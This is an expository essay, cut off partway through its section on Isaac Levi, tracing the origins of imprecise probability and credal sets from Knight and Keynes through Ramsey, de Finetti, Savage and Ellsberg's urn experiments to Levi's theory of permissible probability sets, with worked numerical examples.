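# Origins of imprecise probability and credal sets: Knight, Keynes, Ellsberg, Levi and Walley

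## Knight and Keynes in 1921: uncertainty without numbers

Imprecise probability is a family of methods for representing uncertainty when the evidence does not support a single number. Ordinary probability theory gives every event one number between 0 and 1. A forecaster using it must put the chance of rain tomorrow at, say, 0.45, even if the barometer and the clouds point different ways and 0.35 would be just as defensible. With imprecise probabilities, the forecaster can say that the chance is between 0.3 and 0.6. Statisticians, philosophers and economists all use these methods. Two books published in 1921 came early in the idea's history, one by the American economist Frank Knight and one by the British economist John Maynard Keynes.

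### The basic concepts

A probability distribution assigns a non-negative number to each possible outcome, and the numbers add up to 1. Rain 0.3 and no rain 0.7 is a distribution. These probabilities are precise because each event has exactly one. The expected value of a bet is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Under this distribution, a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.3 × £10, or £3.

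Suppose now that the forecaster keeps the set of all distributions that give rain a probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The lower probability of rain is the smallest value it receives from any distribution in the set, 0.3, and the upper probability is the largest, 0.6. The lower probability of no rain comes from the distribution that gives rain the highest probability, so it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the upper probability is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The ticket's expected value ranges from £3 to £6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee. Each distribution is one member's opinion, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

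Event A is more probable than event B only if every distribution in the set gives A the higher probability. Rain is therefore more probable than a six on a fair die, because every distribution puts rain above 1/6. But some distributions put rain above 0.5 and others put it below, so neither rain nor heads on a fair coin is more probable than the other, and this does not mean they are equally probable.

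The bounds alone do not settle every comparison. If every member assigns thunder a probability of two thirds given rain, then the probability of rain with thunder runs from 0.2 to 0.4. That range overlaps with the range for rain, 0.3 to 0.6, but every member assigns rain a higher probability than rain with thunder.

Knight and Keynes both saw the problem this machinery is meant to solve, though they approached it quite differently. Neither developed any of the machinery itself.

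### Knight: risk, uncertainty and profit

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) asked why profits exist. An entrepreneur hires labour and buys materials at prices agreed in advance, and sells the product later. If everyone could foresee the selling price, competition would bid up the price of labour and materials until no profit was left. Profit therefore requires imperfect knowledge of the future, but Knight argued that much imperfect knowledge produces no profit.

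Knight's example, taken from the nineteenth-century economist Hans von Mangoldt, is the bursting of champagne bottles. Nobody can say which bottles will burst, but a large producer can predict roughly how many will. If a producer has 100,000 bottles, 5 per cent burst in an average year (illustrative figures), and the bottles burst independently of one another, the loss will be between about 4,860 and 5,140 bottles in nineteen years out of twenty. The producer can include that loss in the price, like the cost of the corks. The owner of a single house cannot do the same with fire, but an insurer with thousands of houses can, and the premium turns the owner's chance of a fire into a fixed cost. Because every competitor can make the same calculation, it yields no profit. Knight had a forerunner in the economist Fred Taylor. Fiorito and McCann (2024), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurial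 Profit*, point to a 1911 textbook in which Taylor contrasted a brewery's broken bottles with the chance that temperance legislation would destroy the brewery.

Knight distinguished three types of probability. He called the first a priori. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate that the probability of a six is 1/6, and would learn nothing by throwing it a few hundred thousand times. The second, statistical probability, is what an insurer uses for the chance that a building will burn. The proportion of buildings lost to fire can't be calculated from general principles, so it has to be found by counting. The third type is estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to extend a factory. The manufacturer weighs the various factors and forms an opinion, but the decision is so nearly unique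 that there is no body of similar cases from which to calculate a rate of success.

The three cases differ in how alike their instances are. Throws of a die differ only in ways that are really indeterminate. Buildings are roughly alike, and insurers keep dividing them into finer classes. The factory extension has very few similar cases. Knight admitted that this is a matter of degree, and that one could always compile a success rate for factory extensions by defining "similar" loosely enough. One could also group the decisions by person, and ask how often this manufacturer's judgments have turned out well. He thought that businesses do this constantly when they choose managers and set their pay. In his next chapter, Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty", but the boundary between them is less sharp than those labels imply.

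The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters for Knight's theory of profit. No one can turn true uncertainty into a fixed cost by pooling it, so the entrepreneur has to bear it, relying on their own judgment. The entrepreneur pays the agreed costs and takes whatever gain or loss remains.

Knight also insisted that the manufacturer makes two judgments, an estimate of how the extension will turn out and an estimate of how far to trust the first. The economist Irving Fisher had held that there is only one, the feeling of probability itself. Knight answered that action depends as much on confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. He combined the two judgments into a single number, describing the uncertainty that a person finally feels as the product of two ratios, so that an estimate of 0.8, trusted to a degree of 0.75, would come out at 0.6. The arithmetic is incomplete,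 because it leaves out whatever chance the extension has if the estimate is wrong. A person who half trusts an estimate of 0.8 might well prefer to work with a range instead, which would be a step towards sets of distributions.

Knight was just as orthodox about betting. In his example, one person knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, while another knows that it contains three red balls for every black one. Knight conceded that in a wager the first person "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". In the next chapter he said more generally that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a decision taken as an isolated case, and matters only where there are cases to group. Knight therefore gave no reason to bet differently on a known urn and an unknown one, although Daniel Ellsberg took up his distinction in 1961 to argue that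 people reasonably do.

Historians of economics disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. On one reading he meant outcomes that nobody can insure against, because there is no class of instances to pool. On another he meant every situation in which people act on subjective expectations about the future. His statement that grouping can turn any measurable uncertainty into certainty fits the first reading, while his statement that a person's own opinion of the chances decides their conduct fits the second. Emmett, in *Uncertainty and the social organization of economic activity*, emphasizes unpredictable change, which upsets people's plans and keeps competition imperfect. The disagreement matters less for the history of imprecise probability, because on any of these readings the entrepreneur can have a number in mind. Knight described the value that people put on their own estimates as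 "a ratio, expressed by a proper fraction", though no frequency backs it.

### Keynes: probability as a logical relation

Keynes (1921) made the stronger claim that in many cases probability has no numerical value. In *A Treatise on Probability*, he took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and wrote *a/h* for the probability of the conclusion *a* on the evidence *h*. He wrote certainty as 1, when *h* proves *a*, and impossibility as 0, when *h* disproves *a*. Arguments that lend a conclusion some support without proving it fall in between.

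On this view no statement is probable in itself, just as no town is three miles away in itself. The philosopher C. D. Broad gave a good example in a review of the book. Suppose, wrote Broad (1922), in *Critical Notices*, that all you know about a man is that he has just swallowed arsenic. It is then highly probable that he will be dead within half an hour. If you learn that he has also taken an emetic, his death is much less probable on the combined evidence. Neither probability is more correct than the other, because they are relations to different evidence. Keynes held that such relations are objective, though he allowed that some people perceive them better than others. (Frank Ramsey, a younger colleague at Cambridge, soon replied that he could not perceive them at all.)

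Keynes argued that Lloyd's of London's willingness to insure almost anything does not show that every probability has a numerical degree. On 23 August 1912 Lloyd's quoted 60 per cent to cover a loss should Woodrow Wilson win the American presidency, 30 per cent for William Taft and 20 per cent for Theodore Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who could place equal amounts of insurance against all three was sure of a 10 per cent profit, however arbitrary the separate figures. An underwriter only needs a premium that exceeds the risk, so a quoted rate shows at most that the probability is below a certain figure.

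Keynes also discussed a court case, *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911). One of fifty finalists for twelve prizes in a newspaper's beauty competition had lost her chance of winning. An appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. Keynes observed that the judge could get this number only by ignoring relevant evidence, namely that the woman had come first in her district and that the final choice depended on one man's taste.

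For arguments to which nobody can give a number, Keynes saw four possible accounts:

- There is no probability at all.
- There is a probability, but not all probabilities are measurable in a common unit.
- The number exists, but it is and must remain unknown.
- The number exists and we are capable of finding it, though not always in practice.

Laplace and his followers believed that every probability has a number, even if nobody knows it. Keynes rejected unknown numbers because he saw probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion. New evidence brings a new relation, and cannot reveal a number that the old one had all along. Someone who reads the accident statistics after setting out on a railway journey has a new probability of being killed, though they will naturally feel that they have discovered one they did not know before. A person can be too dull to see how strongly the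 evidence supports a conclusion, but in the hard cases nobody had proposed any method of calculating a number, even an impracticable one.

That leaves a choice between saying that there is no probability and saying that there is one without a number. Keynes thought the choice was partly a matter of wording, and he chose to speak of non-numerical probabilities. Broad remarked that this is much more radical than the view that all probabilities are measurable in theory and merely difficult to measure. It also depends heavily on the relational account. Anyone who takes probability to be a person's own degree of belief can reply that this degree has a number, which the person's bets will reveal.

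### Probabilities that cannot be ranked

Keynes went further and denied that we can always say which of two probabilities is greater. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set is the largest, the second varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation that is wider in scope. Keynes wrote that "there is, surely, no answer" to the question of which generalisation is most probable. No common scale exists for weighing the number of experiments against their variety.

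The same can happen within a single question. Suppose you are going for a walk, and the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. In that case, he thought, the choice to take an umbrella is arbitrary, and it is rational to follow your whim and waste no time debating it. Knight's advice on the urn also leaves a person free to go either way, but Knight reached it by treating the chances as equal. If the chances of rain were equal, one more black cloud, as further evidence, would make rain more likely than not, but it may change nothing if the two sides are not comparable.

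To explain how this is possible, Keynes replaced quantity with order. Many paths lead from impossibility to certainty, and they may cross. One probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty on the same path, but two probabilities on separate paths need not be comparable. Keynes compared this to similarity between books. A book bound in blue morocco and a book bound in red calf are both more like a book in red morocco than a book in blue calf is. But there may be no way to say which of the two is more like the red morocco book, because one matches it in leather and the other in colour.

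Keynes drew the paths in a diagram. A straight line runs from impossibility through A, a numerical probability, to certainty, and six non-numerical probabilities lie off it. V is below A. X and Y are both above W, but they cannot be compared with each other or with A. A set of distributions produces similar relations under the unanimity rule, and two distributions are enough to reproduce every comparison he lists. The numbers below are an illustration and are not his.

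| Probability | First distribution | Second distribution | What Keynes states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | numerical; above V |
| V | 0.20 | 0.30 | below A, W, X and Y |
| W | 0.30 | 0.55 | above V and Z; below X and Y |
| X | 0.40 | 0.80 | above V, W and Z; not comparable with Y or A |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.60 | above V, W and Z; not comparable with X or A |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.52 | below W, X and Y; not comparable with V |
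| U | 0.05 | 0.90 | not comparable with V, W, X, Y or Z |

For instance, X ranks above W under both distributions, but the two rank X and Y differently. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has read Keynes in roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* calls it unclear whether Keynes would have approved of such models, because he was describing a relation between propositions, not the strength of anyone's belief. That caution seems right, because the table shows only that sets of distributions can fit the diagram, not that Keynes had them in mind. Bernard Koopman and I. J. Good, who later developed Keynes's approach mathematically, had to add much that he had left out.

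### Where numbers come from, and how close one can get without them

Keynes accepted numerical probabilities where the evidence divides the possibilities into equally probable alternatives, as in games of chance. The traditional test for equal probability, which he named the Principle of Indifference, treats alternatives as equally probable if there is no known reason to prefer one to another. Used carelessly, it leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give "this book is red" a probability of 1/2 because it either is or is not red. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so the probabilities of three mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1.5. To avoid this, Keynes restricted the principle to alternatives of the same form that do not split into further alternatives of that form.

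In a footnote he quoted the logician George Boole, who had already rejected 1/2 as the measure of ignorance. In 1857, in his last published work on probability, Boole argued that complete ignorance of an event should be expressed as 0/0, which has no definite value.

A probability without a number may still have numerical limits. Keynes's example was a remark by Charles Darwin, who thought himself no more likely to be right on nearly all points than to toss heads twenty times running. Twenty heads have a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so Darwin had set an upper limit on the probability of his being right without giving that probability a number. Keynes also calculated limits using a method that Boole had devised for a different purpose. Suppose that *x* has a probability of 0.7 and *y* of 0.8, and that nothing is known about how they are connected. The probability that both are true cannot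 be more than 0.7. It cannot be less than 0.5, because *y* is false with probability 0.2, so the probability that *x* is true without *y* is at most 0.2. In general, the probability of both is at most the smaller of the two probabilities and at least their sum minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If *x* and *y* were independent, the answer would be 0.56, but the limits hold without that assumption.

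These are the lower and upper probabilities given by the set of all distributions that assign 0.7 to *x* and 0.8 to *y*. Keynes presented them as limits on a probability and did not have such a set in mind.

### The weight of argument

Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the amount of relevant evidence, which he called the weight of the argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. He wrote that, metaphorically, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference.

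Keynes illustrates weight with two urns. The first contains black and white balls in equal proportions. In the second the proportions are unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. Although Keynes believed in non-numerical probabilities, he put the probability of drawing a white ball at 1/2 for both urns, but said the argument has more weight for the first. He also refused to treat weight as the probability that a probability is right. If the evidence makes a conclusion 1/2 probable, that relation holds however thin the evidence is.

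Keynes was much less sure what use weight has. It seems plausible that we should consider it when deciding what to do, but he could find no clear example, and he doubted that the theory had much practical significance. If more weight is better, we ought to keep gathering evidence, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop. Broad wished that Keynes had explained why we prefer weightier arguments, and suggested that we do so because, when the evidence is scanty, conditions we have not yet discovered may well count against the conclusion.

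Although they wrote on different subjects, Knight and Keynes both confined calculable probabilities to a narrow class of cases, which for Knight meant sufficiently similar instances and for Keynes equally probable alternatives. Both thought that most practical decisions fall outside this class. They also distinguished how favourable an opinion is from how well it is supported, Knight in terms of confidence in an estimate and Keynes in terms of weight. But neither represented belief by a set of distributions. Knight's manufacturer arrives at a single fraction, and Keynes's hardest cases have an order instead of numbers. Both even assigned equal chances to draws from an urn of unknown composition, which later writers would use as the standard example of a case that calls for a set.

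## The case for a single probability and Ellsberg's challenge

Between 1926 and 1954, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage argued that rational people have a single probability for every event, however little evidence they have. Ramsey and de Finetti tied probability to betting, and Savage derived it from rules about preference. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged this view with questions about coloured balls in urns. Many people, including Savage, answered them in a way that no single probability can explain.

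### Ramsey: from logical relations to bets

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey suspected that nobody, himself included, perceives the logical relations on which Keynes's theory rests, because people agree so little about which relation holds between any two statements. He argued that people know the general laws of probability but hardly any instances, as if everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether a given object was round or square. He added that even in the simplest cases, which should be the easiest to judge, nobody claims to know the probability, such as that of "this is red" given "that is blue".

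A follower of Keynes could say that this probability has no number. Ramsey thought such a probability would be of little use to science, and he found the idea paradoxical. If you have seen a billion round things that were all red, he argued, the probability that the next one is red must be comparable with a number. If it was not comparable at the start, it must suddenly become so at some point, say after 233 instances. This is a good argument against a sharp divide between numerical and non-numerical probabilities. It has less force against a range, which can start wide and narrow gradually as the instances come in.

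Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. For example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks, but is not sure, that one road is right, and could cross the fields to ask someone the way. Reaching the right place is worth 10 units more to her than reaching the wrong one, and she would cross the fields only if the inconvenience were at most 2 units. Her degree of belief that the road is right is then 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, because removing a 0.2 chance of losing 10 units is worth 2 units to her.

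Bets can measure how strongly a person believes something, but stating them in money distorts the result, since an extra pound matters less to the rich and some people enjoy gambling. Ramsey therefore showed how to construct a scale of value from a person's preferences and state the bets in its units. On this scale, someone who is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 6 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it does not believes in rain to degree 0.6.

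On this account even a hesitant belief has a number, because the person would still act one way or another. Ramsey did not think the number was exact. He said that some beliefs can be measured more accurately than others, and that working out his system in full would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when only two are valid.

### De Finetti: one price for both sides of a bet

Ramsey also remarked that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could lose money to "a cunning better" whatever the outcome. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician who reached similar ideas independently, made this the basis of his theory. He defined a probability as the amount a person would stake on an event divided by the prize (Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, 2014, *De Finetti on Uncertainty*).

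Suppose one ticket pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and another pays £10 if it does not. You name a price for each ticket, and your opponent then decides whether you must buy or sell it at that price.

- If you name £6 and £5, your opponent sells you both tickets. You pay £11 and collect £10, so you lose £1 in any weather.
- If you name £4 and £5, your opponent buys both from you. You receive £9 and pay out £10, and again you lose £1.

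You are safe only if the two prices add up to £10, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. The addition rule follows in the same way. Suppose you price a £10 ticket on a red ball at £3, one on a black ball at £1 and one on "red or black" at £5. Your opponent sells you the "red or black" ticket and buys the other two from you. The payouts cancel, so you lose £1 whichever ball is drawn.

De Finetti's argument needs no theory of evidence, but it assumes both that nobody wants to lose money for certain and that you will buy and sell at the same price. Ellsberg later called the second assumption "fairly gratuitous", according to Zappia's *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (2015). The statistician Cedric Smith had shown in 1961 what happens without it. The forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6 will pay up to £3 for the ticket on rain and up to £4 for the ticket on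 no rain. If she buys both at those prices, she pays £7 and collects £10. She will sell them for at least £6 and £7, so if she sells both, she receives at least £13 and pays out £10. Neither pair of trades gives her a sure loss. Buying prices avoid a sure loss as long as they total no more than £10, and they total exactly £10 only in the special case where she would buy and sell each ticket at the same price. De Finetti's argument therefore establishes a single probability only for people who already set one price for both buying and selling.

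### Savage's postulates

A defender of single probabilities can reply that people can decline a bet but cannot avoid every decision. Knight's manufacturer, for example, must either extend the factory or not. Savage, an American statistician, built his theory on choices of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He set out seven postulates about a person's preferences between acts, where an act is anything whose outcome depends on how the world turns out.

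The first postulate, P1, requires a complete ordering. A person must prefer one of any two acts or be indifferent between them, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. The second, P2, is the sure-thing principle. Suppose two bets both pay £50 if it rains and differ only in what they pay if it stays dry. If you prefer the first bet, you should still prefer it if both instead paid nothing in the rain, or both paid £1,000. Your choice makes no difference if it rains, so only the dry case should count. Savage knew of no other principle, except perhaps the ordering itself, that "finds such ready acceptance".

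Under another postulate, P4, which event you would rather stake a prize on should not depend on the size of the prize. Savage proved that if your preferences satisfy all seven postulates, you act as if you gave each event a single probability and each outcome a single utility, a number for how much you value that outcome, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility.

If he was right, Knight's uncertainty becomes risk. Suppose the manufacturer can choose between a prize if the factory extension succeeds and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls whose make-up is known. The manufacturer will choose the urn if all the balls are red and the extension if none are. Under P1, the manufacturer must be able to rank the two options at every number in between, so at some point the choice switches. If it switches at 65 red balls, the manufacturer's probability of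 success is about 0.65, even though no record of similar extensions exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already written in 1951 that with Knight's distinction "it is not clear how much is gained".

Savage meant his postulates as standards, and he proposed testing them by asking whether you would want to correct yourself if you found you had broken one. He also admitted that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that he knew of no theory, including his own, that made this feeling precise.

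### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, accepted Savage's test and looked for cases in which reasonable people would fail it and not wish to change. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two such cases.

In Ellsberg's first example, Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in a proportion you do not know, and Urn II contains 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and the same is true for black.

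If these people assign probabilities to drawing red and black from Urn I, their first preference implies that the probability of red is below 0.5, and their second implies the same for black. The two probabilities then add up to less than 1, although every ball in the urn is red or black. A minority prefer Urn I for both colours, and their two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

Ellsberg reported that many people still chose Urn II when it held only 49 balls of the colour they were betting on, so they were not merely breaking a tie between equal chances. They were giving up a little of their chance of winning in order to know what it was.

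His other urn tests the sure-thing principle directly. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II, and IV to III. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II means that *r* is greater than *b*. Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, so *b* is greater than *r*. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. An unusual way of valuing money can't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two prizes. The choices break P2, since I and II pay the same on yellow, as do III and IV, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

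### How strong the evidence is

Ellsberg's questions were hypothetical. He put them to colleagues and seminar audiences in what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he did not report how many people gave each answer. He cited one almost identical experiment, by John Chipman, who had supervised his undergraduate thesis. Chipman filled boxes with the heads and stems of broken matches and offered 25 cents for drawing a head. In one session, people chose between a box with 50 heads and 50 stems and a box whose contents were unknown except for a sample of five heads and five stems. Ellsberg wrote that the results strongly supported his own.

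*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) surveys controlled studies that have since found the same tendency in students, business owners, actuaries and executives. In one of the more informative studies, MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) varied the share of red balls in an urn of 100 across seven values from 0.20 to 0.50. When red is rare, people should bet on black in the first pair of bets and against red in the second. When red is common, they should make the opposite choice in both pairs. The sure-thing principle requires both choices to switch at the same share. MacCrimmon and Larsson found a range of shares in which people had switched in the first pair but not in the second, and violations of the principle were most frequent at 0.33.

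Several teams found that aversion to unknown probabilities shrinks substantially, but does not vanish, when people price each bet separately instead of choosing between two. Halevy (2007), using prizes of $2 and $20, added an urn whose composition was drawn by lottery, with every composition equally likely, and another that was equally likely to be all red or all black. Both offer an even chance of winning overall. People who treated these two-stage lotteries as equivalent to a simple one were typically also indifferent between the known and unknown urns. Some of what looks like a dislike of unknown probabilities may therefore be difficulty with two-stage lotteries.

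### Ellsberg's decision rule

Ellsberg attributed the choices to ambiguity, meaning that the information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. People facing the three-colour urn know that a third of the balls are red, which rules out most distributions. This leaves a set of distributions that still seem reasonable, in which red has probability 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. One of them, 1/3 for each colour, may stand out as the best estimate, but the person may have little confidence in it.

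Ellsberg proposed that such a person gives each bet an index and chooses the bet with the highest. If *ρ* is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1, then

index = *ρ* × (expectation on the best estimate) + (1 − *ρ*) × (worst expectation in the set).

With a confidence of 1/4, and with dollars standing in for utility, the four bets come out as follows.

| Bet | Best-estimate expectation | Worst expectation | Index |
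|---|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| II (black) | 33.3 | 0 | 8.3 |
| III (red or yellow) | 66.7 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Bet II, for example, is worth nothing if the urn has no black balls, so its index is 1/4 × 33.3, or about 8.3. For any confidence below 1, the rule ranks I above II and IV above III, as most people do. At a confidence of 3/4, II rises to 25 and III to 58.3, so the gaps narrow. At full confidence the gaps disappear, and the rule is consistent with Savage's theory.

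The person in this example acts as if black had a probability of 1/12 when betting on it and 7/12 when betting against it. Ellsberg saw this as precaution rather than pessimism, because the person gives the worst case extra weight without expecting it. A confidence of 1/4 implies great caution. If every composition of Urn I counts as reasonable, a bet on red from it has an index of 12.5, and the person would rather bet on red from an urn known to hold only 13 red balls in 100.

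The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea of calculating expectations over a set of distributions. In 1951 he proposed that someone who knows only that the true distribution belongs to a certain set should rank each act by a weighted average of its highest and lowest expectations. Ellsberg presented an equivalent rule in December 1960. Before publication he replaced it with one based on work by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, from whom he took the best estimate and the confidence parameter. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the extreme case in which only the worst expectation counts. Under their maxmin rule, the four bets are worth 33, 0, 33 and 67, which leads to the same two preferences.

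### The thesis of 1962 and its debt to Keynes

A rule that adds only the worst case to the best estimate can never favour an ambiguous bet over a known one with the same best estimate. Ellsberg's 1962 doctoral thesis contains an example in which people might. One urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours, and another holds 100 balls of those colours in unknown proportions. Ellsberg expected many people to choose the unknown urn when betting on a single colour, because a 10 per cent chance is poor anyway and the unknown chance might be much better. Kahn and Sarin (1988) later found a similar pattern with losses, in which people tended to dislike ambiguity about a small chance of suffering a loss but to welcome it about a small chance of escaping one.

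The thesis therefore brought back Hurwicz's best case, replacing the worst expectation in the rule with a weighted average of the best and worst. Suppose that confidence is 1/4, the best case gets a weight of 0.2 in that average, and every composition counts as reasonable. A bet on one of the ten colours then scores 17.5 for the unknown urn and 10 for the known urn, while a bet on red scores 27.5 for Urn I and 50 for Urn II. The same person seeks ambiguity in the first case and avoids it in the second. However, the two free parameters that allow this flexibility also make the rule harder to refute.

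Ellsberg read Keynes's *Treatise* only after finishing his article. In his thesis, he credits Keynes with formally introducing the idea that two beliefs may not be comparable, and Zappia notes that he treats the weight of argument as close to ambiguity. Ellsberg compared Keynes's walker, who sees a high barometer and black clouds, to a President whose intelligence experts give different precise estimates of Soviet weapons. He took the idea of giving a belief a lower and an upper probability from Keynes's successors Koopman and Good. He accepted Smith's argument that such beliefs need not lead to a sure loss. The thesis was not published until 2001, and few people read it before then.

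### Do the choices show a mistake?

Savage had faced a similar challenge in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais showed him a choice between lotteries with known probabilities and Savage's answers violated his own postulates. On reflection he reversed one answer and said that he had corrected an error. He did not reverse his answers about Ellsberg's urns, at least when Ellsberg last tested him, and he never published a systematic reply. In a 1962 letter to de Finetti he allowed that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was saying, and he told another correspondent that he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic assumptions.

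The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that someone who distrusts Urn I can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If 20 of the urn's 100 balls are red, a bet on red wins with probability 0.2 and a bet on black with probability 0.8. The coin makes each bet equally likely, so the overall chance of winning is 0.5. The same is true for any other composition, so Raiffa argued that there is no reason to pay more to bet on Urn II.

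This is a good reason not to pay extra when you can choose the colour, but Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour and asked only about the urn. Raiffa's version for the three-colour urn avoids this limitation. It compares two packages, each settled by a coin toss. The first gives bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the second gives II on heads and III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should presumably prefer the first package. But each package gives an even chance of $100 whatever ball is drawn, so Raiffa concluded that "something must give".

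Under Ellsberg's rule, the step from the parts to the package fails. Both packages have an index of 50, because the coin removes the ambiguity, although II and III on their own average only 25. Raiffa's step is very close to the sure-thing principle, with the coin in place of the rain, so a person who rejects that principle has no reason to accept it. But the rule has an awkward consequence. Before the toss, a coin-decided bet on Urn I is worth $50 to our cautious person. After the toss, the same bet is worth $12.50, whichever color the coin picks. The person has learned nothing about the urn, yet would now sell for $13 something that was worth $50 a moment earlier. A defender of the rule has to explain why the person should not stick to the original plan.

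Ellsberg's claim has held up well as a description of how people choose, at least for bets with a moderate chance of winning. Counting people's first responses cannot settle whether their choices are rational. For that, Ellsberg relied on what Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, call "deliberate violators", people who understand the postulates, see that they have broken them and stand by their choices. His evidence that such people exist consists of informal answers from a few distinguished theorists. This evidence still counts against Savage, whose test of a postulate was whether people accept it on reflection, but it is much weaker for anyone who thinks a principle of rationality can bind people who reject it. Ellsberg claimed only that nobody was entitled to dismiss the violators as irrational, not that he had proved them right.

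Someone who sides with them still has to decide which postulate to give up. Ellsberg's rule drops P2 but keeps P1, since it ranks every pair of bets by an index. Keynes's example of a walker who cannot say whether rain is more likely than not suggests giving up P1's complete ordering instead, as the philosopher Isaac Levi did.

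## Isaac Levi: belief as a set of probabilities

Before Levi, Keynes's successors Koopman and Good developed rules for reasoning with incomplete orderings, in which some probabilities cannot be ranked. Levi added an account of what it means to hold beliefs of this kind and how a person who holds them should choose.

### Koopman and Good

Koopman's 1940 axioms govern comparisons of the form "this hypothesis, on this evidence, is no more probable than that hypothesis, on that evidence". Terrence Fine sets them out in *Logical (Conditional) Probability* (1973). For example, no hypothesis is more probable than one proved by its evidence, and if A is no more probable than B, and B is no more probable than C, then A is no more probable than C. Koopman did not require every pair to be comparable. He left the comparisons to each person's intuition, which he thought rested on a basis "as much of the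 aesthetic as of the logical order".

To get numerical probabilities, Koopman assumed that for any *n* there are *n* mutually exclusive statements that a person considers equally probable, like the tickets in a fair lottery. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is more probable than a win for one of the first 30 tickets out of 100 and less probable than a win for one of the first 60, but cannot compare it with a win for any number of tickets in between. Rain then has a lower probability of 0.3 and an upper probability of 0.6.

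Good, a British statistician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park, pictured belief as a black box. A person puts in judgements as inequalities, the box applies the ordinary laws of probability, and more inequalities come out. If you judge that rain has a probability of at least 0.3, and that thunder has a probability of at least 0.5 given rain, you can conclude that rain with thunder has a probability of at least 0.15.

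On the usual reading of Good, the box contains a precise probability function that its owner cannot inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he held quite this view, since he may have meant the precise function only as an aid to calculation. Levi accepted the usual reading, and much of his argument is about whether the box has to contain a single function.

### Full belief, commitment and credal set

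Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, set out his theory in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and then in a book, *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He divided a person's state of belief into two parts.

In Levi's account, a person's corpus of full beliefs and their confirmational commitment together determine their present credal set. The corpus contains everything the person takes for granted and whatever follows logically from it. Someone drawing balls from an urn, for example, may take for granted that they can tell the colours apart and that nobody is swapping the balls. The confirmational commitment is a rule that assigns a credal set to every corpus the person might come to have. Levi called the members of the person's credal set "permissible", meaning that the person may use any of them to calculate expected utilities.

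In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, Levi (2007) lists the conditions a commitment must meet. A consistent corpus must receive at least one probability function, every function must obey the ordinary laws of probability, and the set of functions must be convex. A person who learns something new must condition every function in the set on it. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage also required the set to have exactly one member, but Levi dropped that requirement.

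Suppose the forecaster learns that the barometer is falling. Every function in her set gives a falling barometer a probability of 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.2 if it is not. The function that started with rain at 0.3 now gives it 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, and the one that started at 0.6 gives it 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. Her range has moved up and its width has narrowed from 0.30 to about 0.23.

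Levi defended conditioning by comparing two bets. One is a bet on rain that lapses, with no gain or loss, if the barometer is not falling. The other is the same bet, offered to someone who already knows the barometer is falling. Levi held that a person should judge the two bets alike, because the case in which the first lapses makes no difference to the choice. Savage's sure-thing principle, which Levi accepted, rests on the same reasoning.

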